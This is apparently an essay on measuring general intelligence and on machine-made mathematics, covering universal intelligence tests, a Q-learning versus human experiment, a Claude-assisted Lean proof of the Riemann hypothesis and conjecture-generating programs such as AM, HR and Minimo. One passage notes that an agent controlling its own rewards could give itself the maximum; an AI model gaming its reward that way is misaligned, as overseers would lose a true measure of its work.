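*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that no general-purpose method exists, and sets this argument against the preference for short descriptions. Bruce Edmonds had made the same argument against Legg and Hutter, because he thought the theorem made universal intelligence impossible. They replied that it didn't apply because they had not weighted all environments equally. This is correct, but it means that their measure depends on whether they chose the right weights.

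Another response justifies the weighting by the structure of real-world problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that almost all long strings have no description much shorter than themselves, so under equal weights nearly every problem would amount to predicting noise. Real problems share a kind of structure, and the paper argues that neural networks have a built-in bias towards it. This is a good reason to think that general-purpose learning is possible. But the claim is about "real-world learning problems we care about", so it doesn't supply a weighting that is independent of human interests.

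### A test that can stop at any time

Even with an agreed language, nobody could calculate a universal intelligence score exactly. A practical test has to sample environments and approximate their description lengths. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this for programs. They describe the definition as "non-anthropocentric" but concede that building a test from it is not straightforward.

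Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed a test for any person, animal or machine, at any level of ability and any speed. They called it an "anytime" test because the tester can stop it at any point and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test lasts. The test adapts to the examinee, so a very able one does not spend the whole session on trivial problems.

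Hernández-Orallo and Dowe found several features of Legg and Hutter's definition that would cause trouble in a short test. Some environments give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they can't measure its ability, and others might take far too long to respond. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore required environments to respond immediately, to distinguish between good and bad agents, and to be balanced so that scores could be combined fairly. They also needed a computable measure of complexity, and they gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had.

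A universal test still needs a way to communicate with each examinee. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) mention Stephen Hawking, whose limited speech and movement would have severely hindered him on an ordinary intelligence test. Their approach lets the tester change how the examinee sees and responds to the environment while keeping the problem the same.

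### Twenty people against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues tried a simplified version of the test without the adaptive part. The examinee moved around a small network of cells with two other characters, Good and Evil, each repeating the same sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones, so the best plan was to predict where Good would go next. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random moves would earn 0 on average.

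The human examinees were 20 students and staff from a university department. Each played seven games on networks of three to nine cells, making 350 moves in all, which the researchers expected to take about 20 minutes. They saw coloured squares with neutral symbols for the characters. Nobody told them which symbol was Good or that the moves followed a pattern.

The people were compared with Q-learning, a standard learning program. It keeps a table with an entry for each combination of situation and action, and adjusts an entry according to the reward that follows the action. It played the same games separately and received the contents of the cells as data.

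Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complicated sequences, and complexity correlated more strongly with performance for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

The researchers wrote that they didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent at all, so they concluded that the test was not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as people in a university department. In the master's thesis *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, Insa Cabrera (2011) suspects that the distribution of environments is the cause. If simple environments are by far the most likely, hardly any will require an examinee to build on earlier knowledge or deal with other intelligent beings. People are good at both, but the test gave them little chance to demonstrate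 these abilities.

There are also more ordinary explanations. The researchers had tuned Q-learning in advance by trying 400 combinations of settings for 1,000 sessions each, while the people started without preparation. In a questionnaire afterwards, most participants said they had not understood how the games worked until about halfway through. They also found the coloured squares distracting. The test conditions may therefore have hidden the people's competence rather than the machine's.

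Rejecting the test because people didn't win is awkward for researchers who wanted a measure that did not depend on people. Insa Cabrera says he assumes human superiority without needing a test. Legg and Hutter had been less sure, and wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses. On their definition, the 2011 result could have been a valid finding rather than a reason to reject the test.

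Still, the researchers' reaction was reasonable. People who build a new thermometer check it against ice and boiling water, and would reject one that gave the same reading for both. People can learn languages and run universities, and Q-learning can't, so a measure of general intelligence should probably show a difference. But this kind of check only works with examinees whose abilities are already familiar, so a test that passed it might still be wrong about an unfamiliar kind of competence.

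### Universal psychometrics in 2025 and 2026

The researchers behind the 2011 experiment hoped to found a new discipline, universal psychometrics, which would measure the minds of people, animals and machines in the same way. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, complained that every test in practical use either lacked a mathematical foundation or did not work for every kind of examinee. A popular article by members of the project, The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?*, treated the disappointing comparison with people as a good sign because it showed that the tests could fail. The team was already considering environments with several agents that had evolved together.

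In 2025 and 2026, universal psychometrics still looks more like a research programme than an established way of testing machines. The best-known recent tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3, use people as their standard. Legg and Hutter's definition remains a common starting point for theory, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* discusses it at length and rejects part of it.

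Hernández-Orallo has also taken a more practical approach in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, an OECD chapter that sets out 14 abilities for describing AI systems. He treats them as separable because a machine might have one without the others. A profile of these abilities could reveal unevenness that a single score would hide. But he arrived at the list by reviewing earlier ones from human testing and AI, so it is unlikely to contain an ability that nobody had thought of.

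### An agent that does not want the reward

Choosing a reference machine is a technical problem, and perhaps someone will find a natural choice. The use of rewards raises a more basic difficulty. Legg and Hutter assume that every agent tries to get as much reward as possible, but what earns reward depends on the environment, and in a real test the tester decides it. An agent that pursues something else will score badly however able it is.

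In the 2011 experiment, the instructions told people to collect positive rewards, and programmers had built Q-learning to do the same. A program that ignored the rewards and moved through the cells in its own order would have met Good about as often as Evil, even if that order took a great deal of planning. It would have averaged about zero, the same as a program that moved at random.

An agent that tried to minimise its reward would be easier to notice than one that was indifferent to it. Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since swapping each reward r for 1 − r turns one task into the other. The lowest score belongs to an agent they call AIXI's twin sister, which is as clever as AIXI but tries to minimise its reward. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0.5, a score of 0.1 is therefore evidence of considerable ability. But an indifferent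 agent will tend to score near 0.5, which doesn't distinguish it from an incompetent one.

Legg and Hutter have a partial answer. They grant that an agent might be intelligent without having any objective or wishing to act on the world, but say that its intelligence would then be "unobservable" and of no practical consequence. This is reasonable for an agent that does nothing, but it doesn't cover one that is doing something else, since anyone can observe its behaviour.

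A better reply is that the formula already includes every goal that a program can describe. The sum includes environments that reward an agent for counting grains of sand, and an agent devoted to counting sand would do very well in them. However, the same worlds also appear with every other computable rule for giving rewards. If it takes 20 bits to specify that sand-counting is rewarded, those versions get roughly a millionth of the weight that the worlds would otherwise have. Like Deep Blue, the sand-counter gets excellent results that hardly affect its total. A low total would be fair for a machine that could only count, but it seems wrong for one that could also build ships and outwit rivals, even if it only did so to reach more sand.

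The tester could try rewarding the agent with sand, much as psychologists change the reward for an animal or a child who ignores the usual one. A machine that wanted sand might learn to win at chess if each win brought it a bucketful. The tester could learn a lot about its abilities this way, but only after finding out what it wanted.

For some machines, a more direct method might be to replace the goal and leave the rest alone. AIXI and its twin differ only in whether they seek high or low rewards, so changing the twin's goal would turn the worst score into the best. The measure would then reflect what the machine could do if it sought high rewards. This works only if the goal is a separate part that engineers can find and change. In a trained neural network, the goal may be mixed up with everything else the network has learned, so changing it could also alter the network's abilities.

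The remaining option is to score each agent by its own goal. Legg and Hutter say that a more accurate version of their framework would have a separate goal system, which observes the environment and decides how much reward the agent gets. In principle, that system could represent what the agent wants instead of what the tester wants. But they warn that an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum all the time.

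Leaving the choice of goal to an observer creates a similar problem. Leike and Hutter prove that for any two agents that behave differently, each does better than the other in some environment. They construct an environment that rewards whatever the favoured agent does and punishes anything else. An observer who may choose any goal after watching the agent can likewise choose one that fits whatever it did, so even a stone succeeds if the goal is to lie still. To score an agent fairly by its own goal, the observer needs evidence from its behaviour that it has that goal, and must say in advance what would count as failure.

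## A machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no one has read in full

Mathematicians can agree on a question, and on what would settle it, without agreeing on a method, so mathematics is a good place to look for a machine that reaches a shared goal by means people can't follow. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dated from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Within days, several programs had checked every step, but by the start of December nobody had read the whole proof.

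### What Riemann proposed

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7. Primes thin out at a steady rate, though they look scattered, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any number. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of the first trillion whole numbers, for which the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error stays proportionally small however far anyone counts.

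The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

For s = 2 the sum is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler showed that multiplying the factors 1/(1 − p^(−s)) for every prime p gives the same result, so the function contains information about the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, for well-understood reasons. It also equals zero at infinitely many other points. Riemann hypothesized that all of these other points have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on a single vertical line.

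Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the waves from zeros further to the right grow faster. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld calculated that, if the hypothesis is true, the error is less than (√x × ln x) ÷ (8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. When x is a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million, and the actual error is 38,262. Before 2026, computers had found trillions of zeros on the line, but a single zero off the line would have made the hypothesis false.

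Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. These functions describe how many primes fit a given pattern, such as ending in 7.

### The note and the code

Alpöge published a four-page note and 14 archive files of code in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the size of the code as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. According to the note, the main effort lasted about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

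Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the work started from a method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a comparable result in an easier area of mathematics. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions. Calculus can detect a repeated zero because the polynomial's derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the method did not carry over to Riemann's original problem.

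Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge found this substitute and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, while Freedom Bunker credits Claude with the chain as well. Both report that Alpöge steered the work towards the right approach and that Claude was ahead of him by the end. Alpöge said he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

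Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has used Claude and other AI systems to write a guide to the argument. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes his 15-step outline, which connects the primes with elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions, all of which people had studied for generations. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 in size must be zero. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, presents the guide as a working draft. The 265-page guide still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

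The announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the company had an interest in good news. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and rejected the cynical explanation. His motives matter less than they would for most corporate claims, because he released everything outsiders needed to check the proof.

### How long the proof is

Many early reports, including Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, said the proof was 250,000 pages long. The figure came from a footnote in which Alpöge wrote that he had tried producing a written version and "hit 250,000+ pages". According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said on 23 November that he had been joking, and apologised.

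The Lean code is real, but the joke was about the written version, and nobody has published a document of 250,000 pages. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, uses that figure to convert lines of code into pages, and arrives at just under 1,300 pages for a shortened version of the proof. This may turn out to be about right, but only by luck, so the 250,000-page figure and any estimate based on it are best ignored.

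The number of lines is also a poor guide to difficulty. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean for a theorem that already had a human proof. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how Axiom Math turned about 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines, or roughly 2,100 lines per page. At that rate, Alpöge's code would correspond to about 8,300 pages, though different AI systems wrote the two libraries, and one may use more lines than the other for the same mathematics.

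Much of that length was avoidable. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two rewritten versions. One, at about 300,000 lines, is meant to be readable, and the other, at about 76,000, is meant to be short. A volunteer project had already tried deleting unused code from the original, but this removed only about 8%, and the result would not compile. Sernau's group made the proof about 230 times shorter by restructuring it.

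Jay reports that the final argument needed only 6.6% of the original code. The rest built the tools for it, including a lot of established theory that Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, did not yet contain. Much of the first release was therefore known mathematics written out at enormous length, although its millions of lines had almost no comments and a reader might have mistaken them for an utterly foreign way of doing mathematics.

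Root.cz also mentions two accounts in ordinary mathematical language, 1,155 and 1,687 pages long. AI systems did much of the writing, and as of 1 December nobody had completed an independent review of either. At ten pages a day, a reader would finish the longer one in under six months, so the proof may be unread mainly because it is new.

### How people checked it

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. Volunteers spent the day after Alpöge's announcement answering them. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports their findings. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative have endorsed the paper.

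1. Is the statement correct? People had written it before there was any proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report on the project that included it. In words, it says that if zeta equals zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is there because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, whereas zeta has none at 1.
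2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. At MIT, Andrew Sutherland rebuilt it on a machine with no network connection, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that all 61.5 billion bytes matched.
3. Does it prove that statement, and not one that merely looks similar? Volunteers wrote a separate file with only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis in it. Two comparison programs found that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same.
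4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel, a small program that only checks steps against fixed rules, accepted it. So did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

A proof could still assume what it claims to prove. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and a skipped step shows up on that list as an extra axiom. Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard axioms, none of which concerns primes. Under these axioms, roughly, two statements are equal if each implies the other, one can choose a member of any non-empty collection, and equivalent objects can be treated as the same.

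On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to another family of functions. The code for this result openly adds three axioms based on published theorems. Someone still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems, so the result is less secure than the original.

A proof checker follows fixed rules and works very differently from a language model, so using one to check a model's proof is not circular. A bug in the checker is a more serious worry. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in Lean's kernel from the summer of 2026, which briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem about whole numbers. Independently written checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Two of those that accepted Alpöge's proof, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they can't accept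 a false one, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run, in case the original files contained malicious code.

Human referees have struggled to check long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees studied it for four years and would only say that they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014.

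The evidence that Alpöge's proof is correct is therefore unusually strong. It is slightly stronger for the classical hypothesis than for the generalised one, because the joint statement certifies only the classical one. Sutherland and Rubinstein checked both, and Rubinstein has published the formal statements with an explanation of why they express the hypotheses correctly.

### What the checkers leave out

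The checks establish that the hypothesis follows from Lean's axioms. They don't show which ideas in the proof are important or new, or whether the method would work on other problems. They also don't cover Alpöge's description of the proof, since his note was not part of the code. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", but added that no human understood it yet.

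A slightly earlier case gives some clues to what the machines contributed. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. Some had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that others could contain errors. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, and Mehta counts 719 manuscripts. One result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros are at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie.

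According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, researchers found many familiar ideas when they analysed that proof. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said that people had toyed with these ideas but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them. His first impression was that the full Riemann proof was "completely different". Rubinstein's outline suggests that it too relies heavily on known theory, but the outline isn't finished, so Keating may still be right about the most important steps.

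The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the million dollars it offers for a proof. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. These rules come from a time when mathematicians normally came to accept a proof by reading it.

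### Masullo's draft

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a proof of the hypothesis without using AI, which led to some confusing reports of two proofs on the same day. According to Understanding AI, Masullo's work was an unfinished 900-page draft that he had shared with other mathematicians months earlier. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, adds that Masullo called it incomplete and released it with gaps because of Alpöge's announcement.

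Masullo's draft is a claimed proof that mathematicians were still working through in late November. If it turns out to be correct, it could be easier to learn from than Alpöge's. For now, a reader could study it for months and then find a fatal gap on page 700, while Alpöge's proof almost certainly works.

### Whether an unread proof is worth having

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians need proofs to be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, people who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and could then teach them to others. They also think that a proof gives a special kind of reason for belief, because someone who follows it does not have to take anybody's word for the result. By that standard, a mathematician who has only heard that Lean accepted 17 million lines is relying on testimony.

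De Toffoli and Duede grant that mathematicians often trust each other's results outside their own fields, but they say that anyone can in principle check those results. The same is true of the 76,000-line version, and an ordinary computer can rerun the check in an hour or two. Someone who reruns it hasn't followed the reasoning, but they aren't just taking Anthropic's word for the result. De Toffoli and Duede also acknowledge that ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes. Their account describes well what mathematicians want from a proof, but it gives little reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true.

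In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem arguably had epistemic value without being formally correct. It had a serious gap that took about a year to repair, but number theorists could already learn a great deal from it.

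The best-known statement of this general view is William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Thurston thought mathematicians should aim to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems was only one part of that work. He discussed the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 by having a computer check a very large number of cases. The proof was controversial, and Thurston believed this was because people also wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

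Thurston had caused a similar problem himself. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, in quick succession and wrote them up in a way that few people could absorb. Other mathematicians began to leave the field, partly because they thought he was solving its remaining problems. His theorems were correct and he understood them, but this did not help anyone else much. In later work he put far more effort into explaining how he thought.

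In a 2026 lecture, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked for more work on digesting proofs. He had told an interviewer in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If that is why a solution is valuable, most of the value of Alpöge's proof will come from studying it, and the proof could still be disappointing. Collas (2026) takes a similar view and concludes that, because machines are making written results very easy to produce, institutions need to keep funding the slow work of building a shared understanding.

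But a certified result is valuable even if nobody understands its proof. Mathematicians had proved many results assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version, and all of these became theorems at once. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller described a fast way to test whether a number is prime, using a series of small calculations. Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalised hypothesis holds, about 2(ln n)² of them are enough for a number n. For a 100-digit number this means about 106,000 calculations, at least one of which will show that the number isn't prime if that is the case. Anyone can now rely on this test without understanding the proof, though the practical gain is small because other reliable tests already existed.

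James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, seems to see merit in both views. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he is "super excited" that someone has solved the problem but finds it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a proof that was both correct and understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone", because it would complete a partial dictionary between different branches of mathematics. Lean has verified that the proof is correct, but people are still working to understand it.

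### A short proof that stayed unexplained

They may not succeed, even with a much shorter proof. In 2025 Stephen Wolfram wrote about one that he had obtained by computer in 2000. It concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, and an operation called nand, which gives "false" only when both of its inputs are true. With a dot for nand, Wolfram's result is that all of Boolean algebra follows from a single axiom:

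((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c

It is easy to check that nand obeys this equation, because a, b and c can each be only true or false, which leaves eight cases. Deriving all the other laws from it, such as a·b = b·a, is hard. An automated theorem prover derived them by repeatedly substituting one expression for another. Each substitution is trivial, and the proof is short enough to print in a book. Yet the intermediate formulas don't correspond to any ideas that people recognise, and 25 years later Wolfram still could not explain why the proof worked.

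Alpöge's proof is enormously longer, but it contains much more that mathematicians recognise, so its length may be less of an obstacle than Wolfram's experience suggests.

### A question that people had already asked

It would be mechanistic chauvinism to deny that Claude helped to solve the problem merely because its method is hard to follow. But one proof is weak evidence of an alien competence, because such a competence requires reliable success. Alpöge chose the general approach, and the method looks less alien as people work through it.

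The goal was a human one. Riemann posed the question, later mathematicians made it famous, and Loeffler and Stoll's project stated it in Lean. Few tasks could matter more to the people who would judge the result, so this is almost the reverse of task-selection bias. A checker could confirm the proof without anyone understanding it because people had already decided what would count as success.

Rubinstein reports that the nanoda checker went through 1,484,729 declarations, the separate definitions and theorems on which the main results depend. The checker's rules do not rank these by importance. Five theorems state the results that made the news, and mathematicians knew to look at those five because they had been interested in such questions since the nineteenth century. If a program had chosen its own question and produced an equally long and valid library about it, dozens of volunteers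 would probably not have spent a Saturday compiling the code.

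## Programs that choose their own mathematical questions

Mathematics benchmarks consist of questions that people have already asked. The best-known AI results in mathematics also answer such questions. *Can AI Learn What Makes Math Interesting?* gives two examples: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard on problems written by a committee for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since solved open problems, including one posed by Paul Erdős.

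Mathematicians also have to think of questions. *AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics* (Yang-Hui He, 2024) calls finding the interesting problem vital, and says it often depends on an almost indefinable intuition. One of its examples is Carl Friedrich Gauss, who at 16 studied tables of primes, worked out tens of thousands more by hand, and guessed that there are roughly x ÷ ln x primes up to any large number x. Nobody proved this until 1896. A program that chose its own questions might have very different intuitions from a mathematician's, so programs like this are an obvious place to look for competence at goals people don't share.

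### Why true statements are not enough

A program can easily list theorems by starting from some axioms, applying the rules of logic in every possible way and writing down whatever follows. Early AI researchers called this the British Museum algorithm. Once a program has proved that 2 + 1 = 3, it can prove that "2 + 1 = 3 or 7 is even", that "2 + 1 = 3 or 9 is even", and so on for ever. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, says that this method yields almost nothing anyone would call mathematics. A program therefore needs a measure of interestingness, a numerical stand-in for whatever makes a question or concept worth pursuing.

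The same problem arises with definitions. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that turn old concepts into new ones. Suppose a program has a few rules like these and can multiply positive whole numbers.

1. It starts with "a × b = n". An "exists" rule asks only whether some suitable b exists, which gives the concept "a divides n".
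2. A "size" rule counts how many values of a divide n. This gives the number of divisors of n, which is six for 12.
3. A "specialise" rule fixes that count at 2. The result is "n has exactly two divisors", which is the definition of a prime.

A mathematician would certainly keep the primes. But the program could just as easily have fixed the number of divisors at 1, which describes only the number 1, or at 14, which describes 192, 320, 448 and infinitely many others that nobody has much reason to group together. A "match" rule could set a equal to n in "a divides n" and produce "n divides itself", which is true of every number. The program could then propose that every prime divides itself, and prove it. The specialise rule alone can produce a new definition for every whole number, so the primes would soon be hard to pick out from the rest.

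### AM and its 250 rules of thumb

Lenat (1976) described AM, a program he had written at Stanford to invent mathematical concepts. It began with 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets, and no concept of number. Lenat also gave it 250 rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme cases or generalising a concept that has very few examples. AM used these rules to propose tasks, with reasons for each, and repeatedly carried out the task with the best-rated reasons. Every concept also had a "worth" from 0 to 1,000. Lenat set the starting values, and AM adjusted them as it found patterns.

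*AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) includes part of a run in which AM sorted numbers by how many divisors they had. It found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three. All 11 were perfect squares, and their square roots seemed to have exactly two divisors each. For example, 169 has three divisors, and its square root, 13, has two. AM raised its ratings for the concepts involved. The person watching then told AM to rename "Numbers-with-2-divisors" as "Primes".

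AM went on to conjecture that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It could not prove either. Its best run ended with about 300 concepts, including the original 115. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new ones were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were losers. By "new" he meant new to AM, and he said that "worthwhile" could only be judged in hindsight. On its own, AM found nothing new to mathematics, so Lenat judged its concepts by comparing them with the mathematics he knew.

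Lenat also tested how much AM's preferences mattered. When he gave all the starting concepts the same worth, AM took about three times as long to make the same main discoveries. When he also made it choose at random from every task ever proposed, most of the new concepts were poor and progress was at least a hundred times slower. In another test, he removed the concept of equality. AM never rediscovered it and never reached the idea of a set's size, which was how it had originally arrived at numbers.

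Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in a critique also called *AM*, objected that the program's techniques were "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. In their introduction, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, they complain that researchers sometimes publish a theory that doesn't match their program in detail. Such a mismatch makes it hard to tell how much of a discovery comes from general rules and how much from human choices built into the code. Even the choices Lenat reported were considerable, since he supplied the starting concepts and all the rules, and decided how much each starting concept was worth.

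Lenat denied that he had tuned the rules to reach a particular result. He said that he had excluded any rule that could help in only one situation, and that the same rules led to unique factorisation when AM split numbers into factors and to Goldbach's conjecture when it split them into sums. This is a fair defence against the charge of cheating, but a general rule can still reflect a person's taste. AM's rules also worked less well as its concepts moved further from those Lenat had supplied. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) observed that the generation of automated super-mathematicians that AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

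### HR and five simple measures

Simon Colton's program HR, which he described with Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh in 2000, used a much smaller set of general rules for producing concepts and conjectures. It also had hand-made measures of interest. Tsoukalas and colleagues rebuilt five of them:

- novelty, which depends on how many other concepts have exactly the same examples
- parsimony, which favours concepts with fewer inputs
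- productivity, which depends on how often the program uses a concept to build others
- applicability, the share of known cases that are examples of the concept
- comprehensibility, which is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to construct the concept

If the program has looked only at the numbers from 1 to 10, two of these measures score the concepts from the earlier example as follows.

| Concept | Comprehensibility | Applicability |
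|---|---|---|
| n has exactly two divisors (primes) | 1/3 | 4/10 |
| n has exactly one divisor | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| n has exactly 14 divisors | 1/3 | 0/10 |
| n divides itself | 1/2 | 10/10 |

The useless concept at the bottom scores best on both measures. The primes and the numbers with 14 divisors score the same on comprehensibility, because both take three steps, and all four concepts score the same on parsimony, because each has a single number as its input. The primes might eventually score higher on productivity, but only if the program had already chosen to build on them. None of the measures refers to people, but a person had to decide which ones to include and how much each should count.

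HR's best-known product is probably the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, 8 has four divisors and is divisible by 4. Colton considered these numbers interesting enough to study and publish on. Two mathematicians had already defined them in 1990, so this too was a rediscovery.

### Minimo and conjectures that are hard to prove

In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) tried to do without a human idea of what is interesting. Their system, Minimo, starts with the axioms of a subject and an untrained language model. Its training rewards conjectures that it can prove, but only with difficulty.

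In each round, Minimo generates 200 conjectures, searches for proofs and trains on the results. It treats a proof as harder the less likely the model was to choose its steps. Minimo labels the hardest 10% of proved conjectures "hard" and the easiest half "trivial". As the model improves, conjectures that used to be hard become easy, and it has to come up with harder ones.

At first, Minimo could prove only 10% to 20% of its conjectures, but a failed search often proves something else. A search for a proof that 2 + 1 = 0, for instance, might turn up a proof that 2 + 1 = 3. Poesia and colleagues trained the model on these accidental results as if they had been the goals of its searches. Without this step, the model did not progress beyond easy conjectures.

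The researchers ran Minimo for five rounds each in logic, arithmetic and group theory, the study of operations that can be combined and undone. Its conjectures became harder in all three, and it became better at proving them. They also tested it on questions chosen by people, namely 35 theorems from a 1952 logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to write formal proofs. Minimo's results on both improved steadily, although neither was part of its training.

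By its own measure, then, Minimo was a success. The conjectures themselves are disappointing. One of its early efforts in group theory was e = e, where e is the element that changes nothing when combined with another. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was:

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

The first half of the statement sets (g⁻¹)² equal to e, and combining anything with e leaves it unchanged, so both sides of the second equation equal e. After five rounds, Minimo had progressed from e = e to a nine-step proof of a much longer equation that reduces to e = e.

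Poesia and colleagues blame this partly on Minimo's inability to add definitions or reuse its theorems. Its simplest way to make a conjecture harder was to lengthen it, whereas mathematicians introduce new concepts that let them state difficult results briefly. Rewarding difficulty is also a more general problem because, as Gangloff points out, how hard a theorem is for a prover depends as much on the prover as on the theorem.

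### FERMAT and a list of 180 right answers

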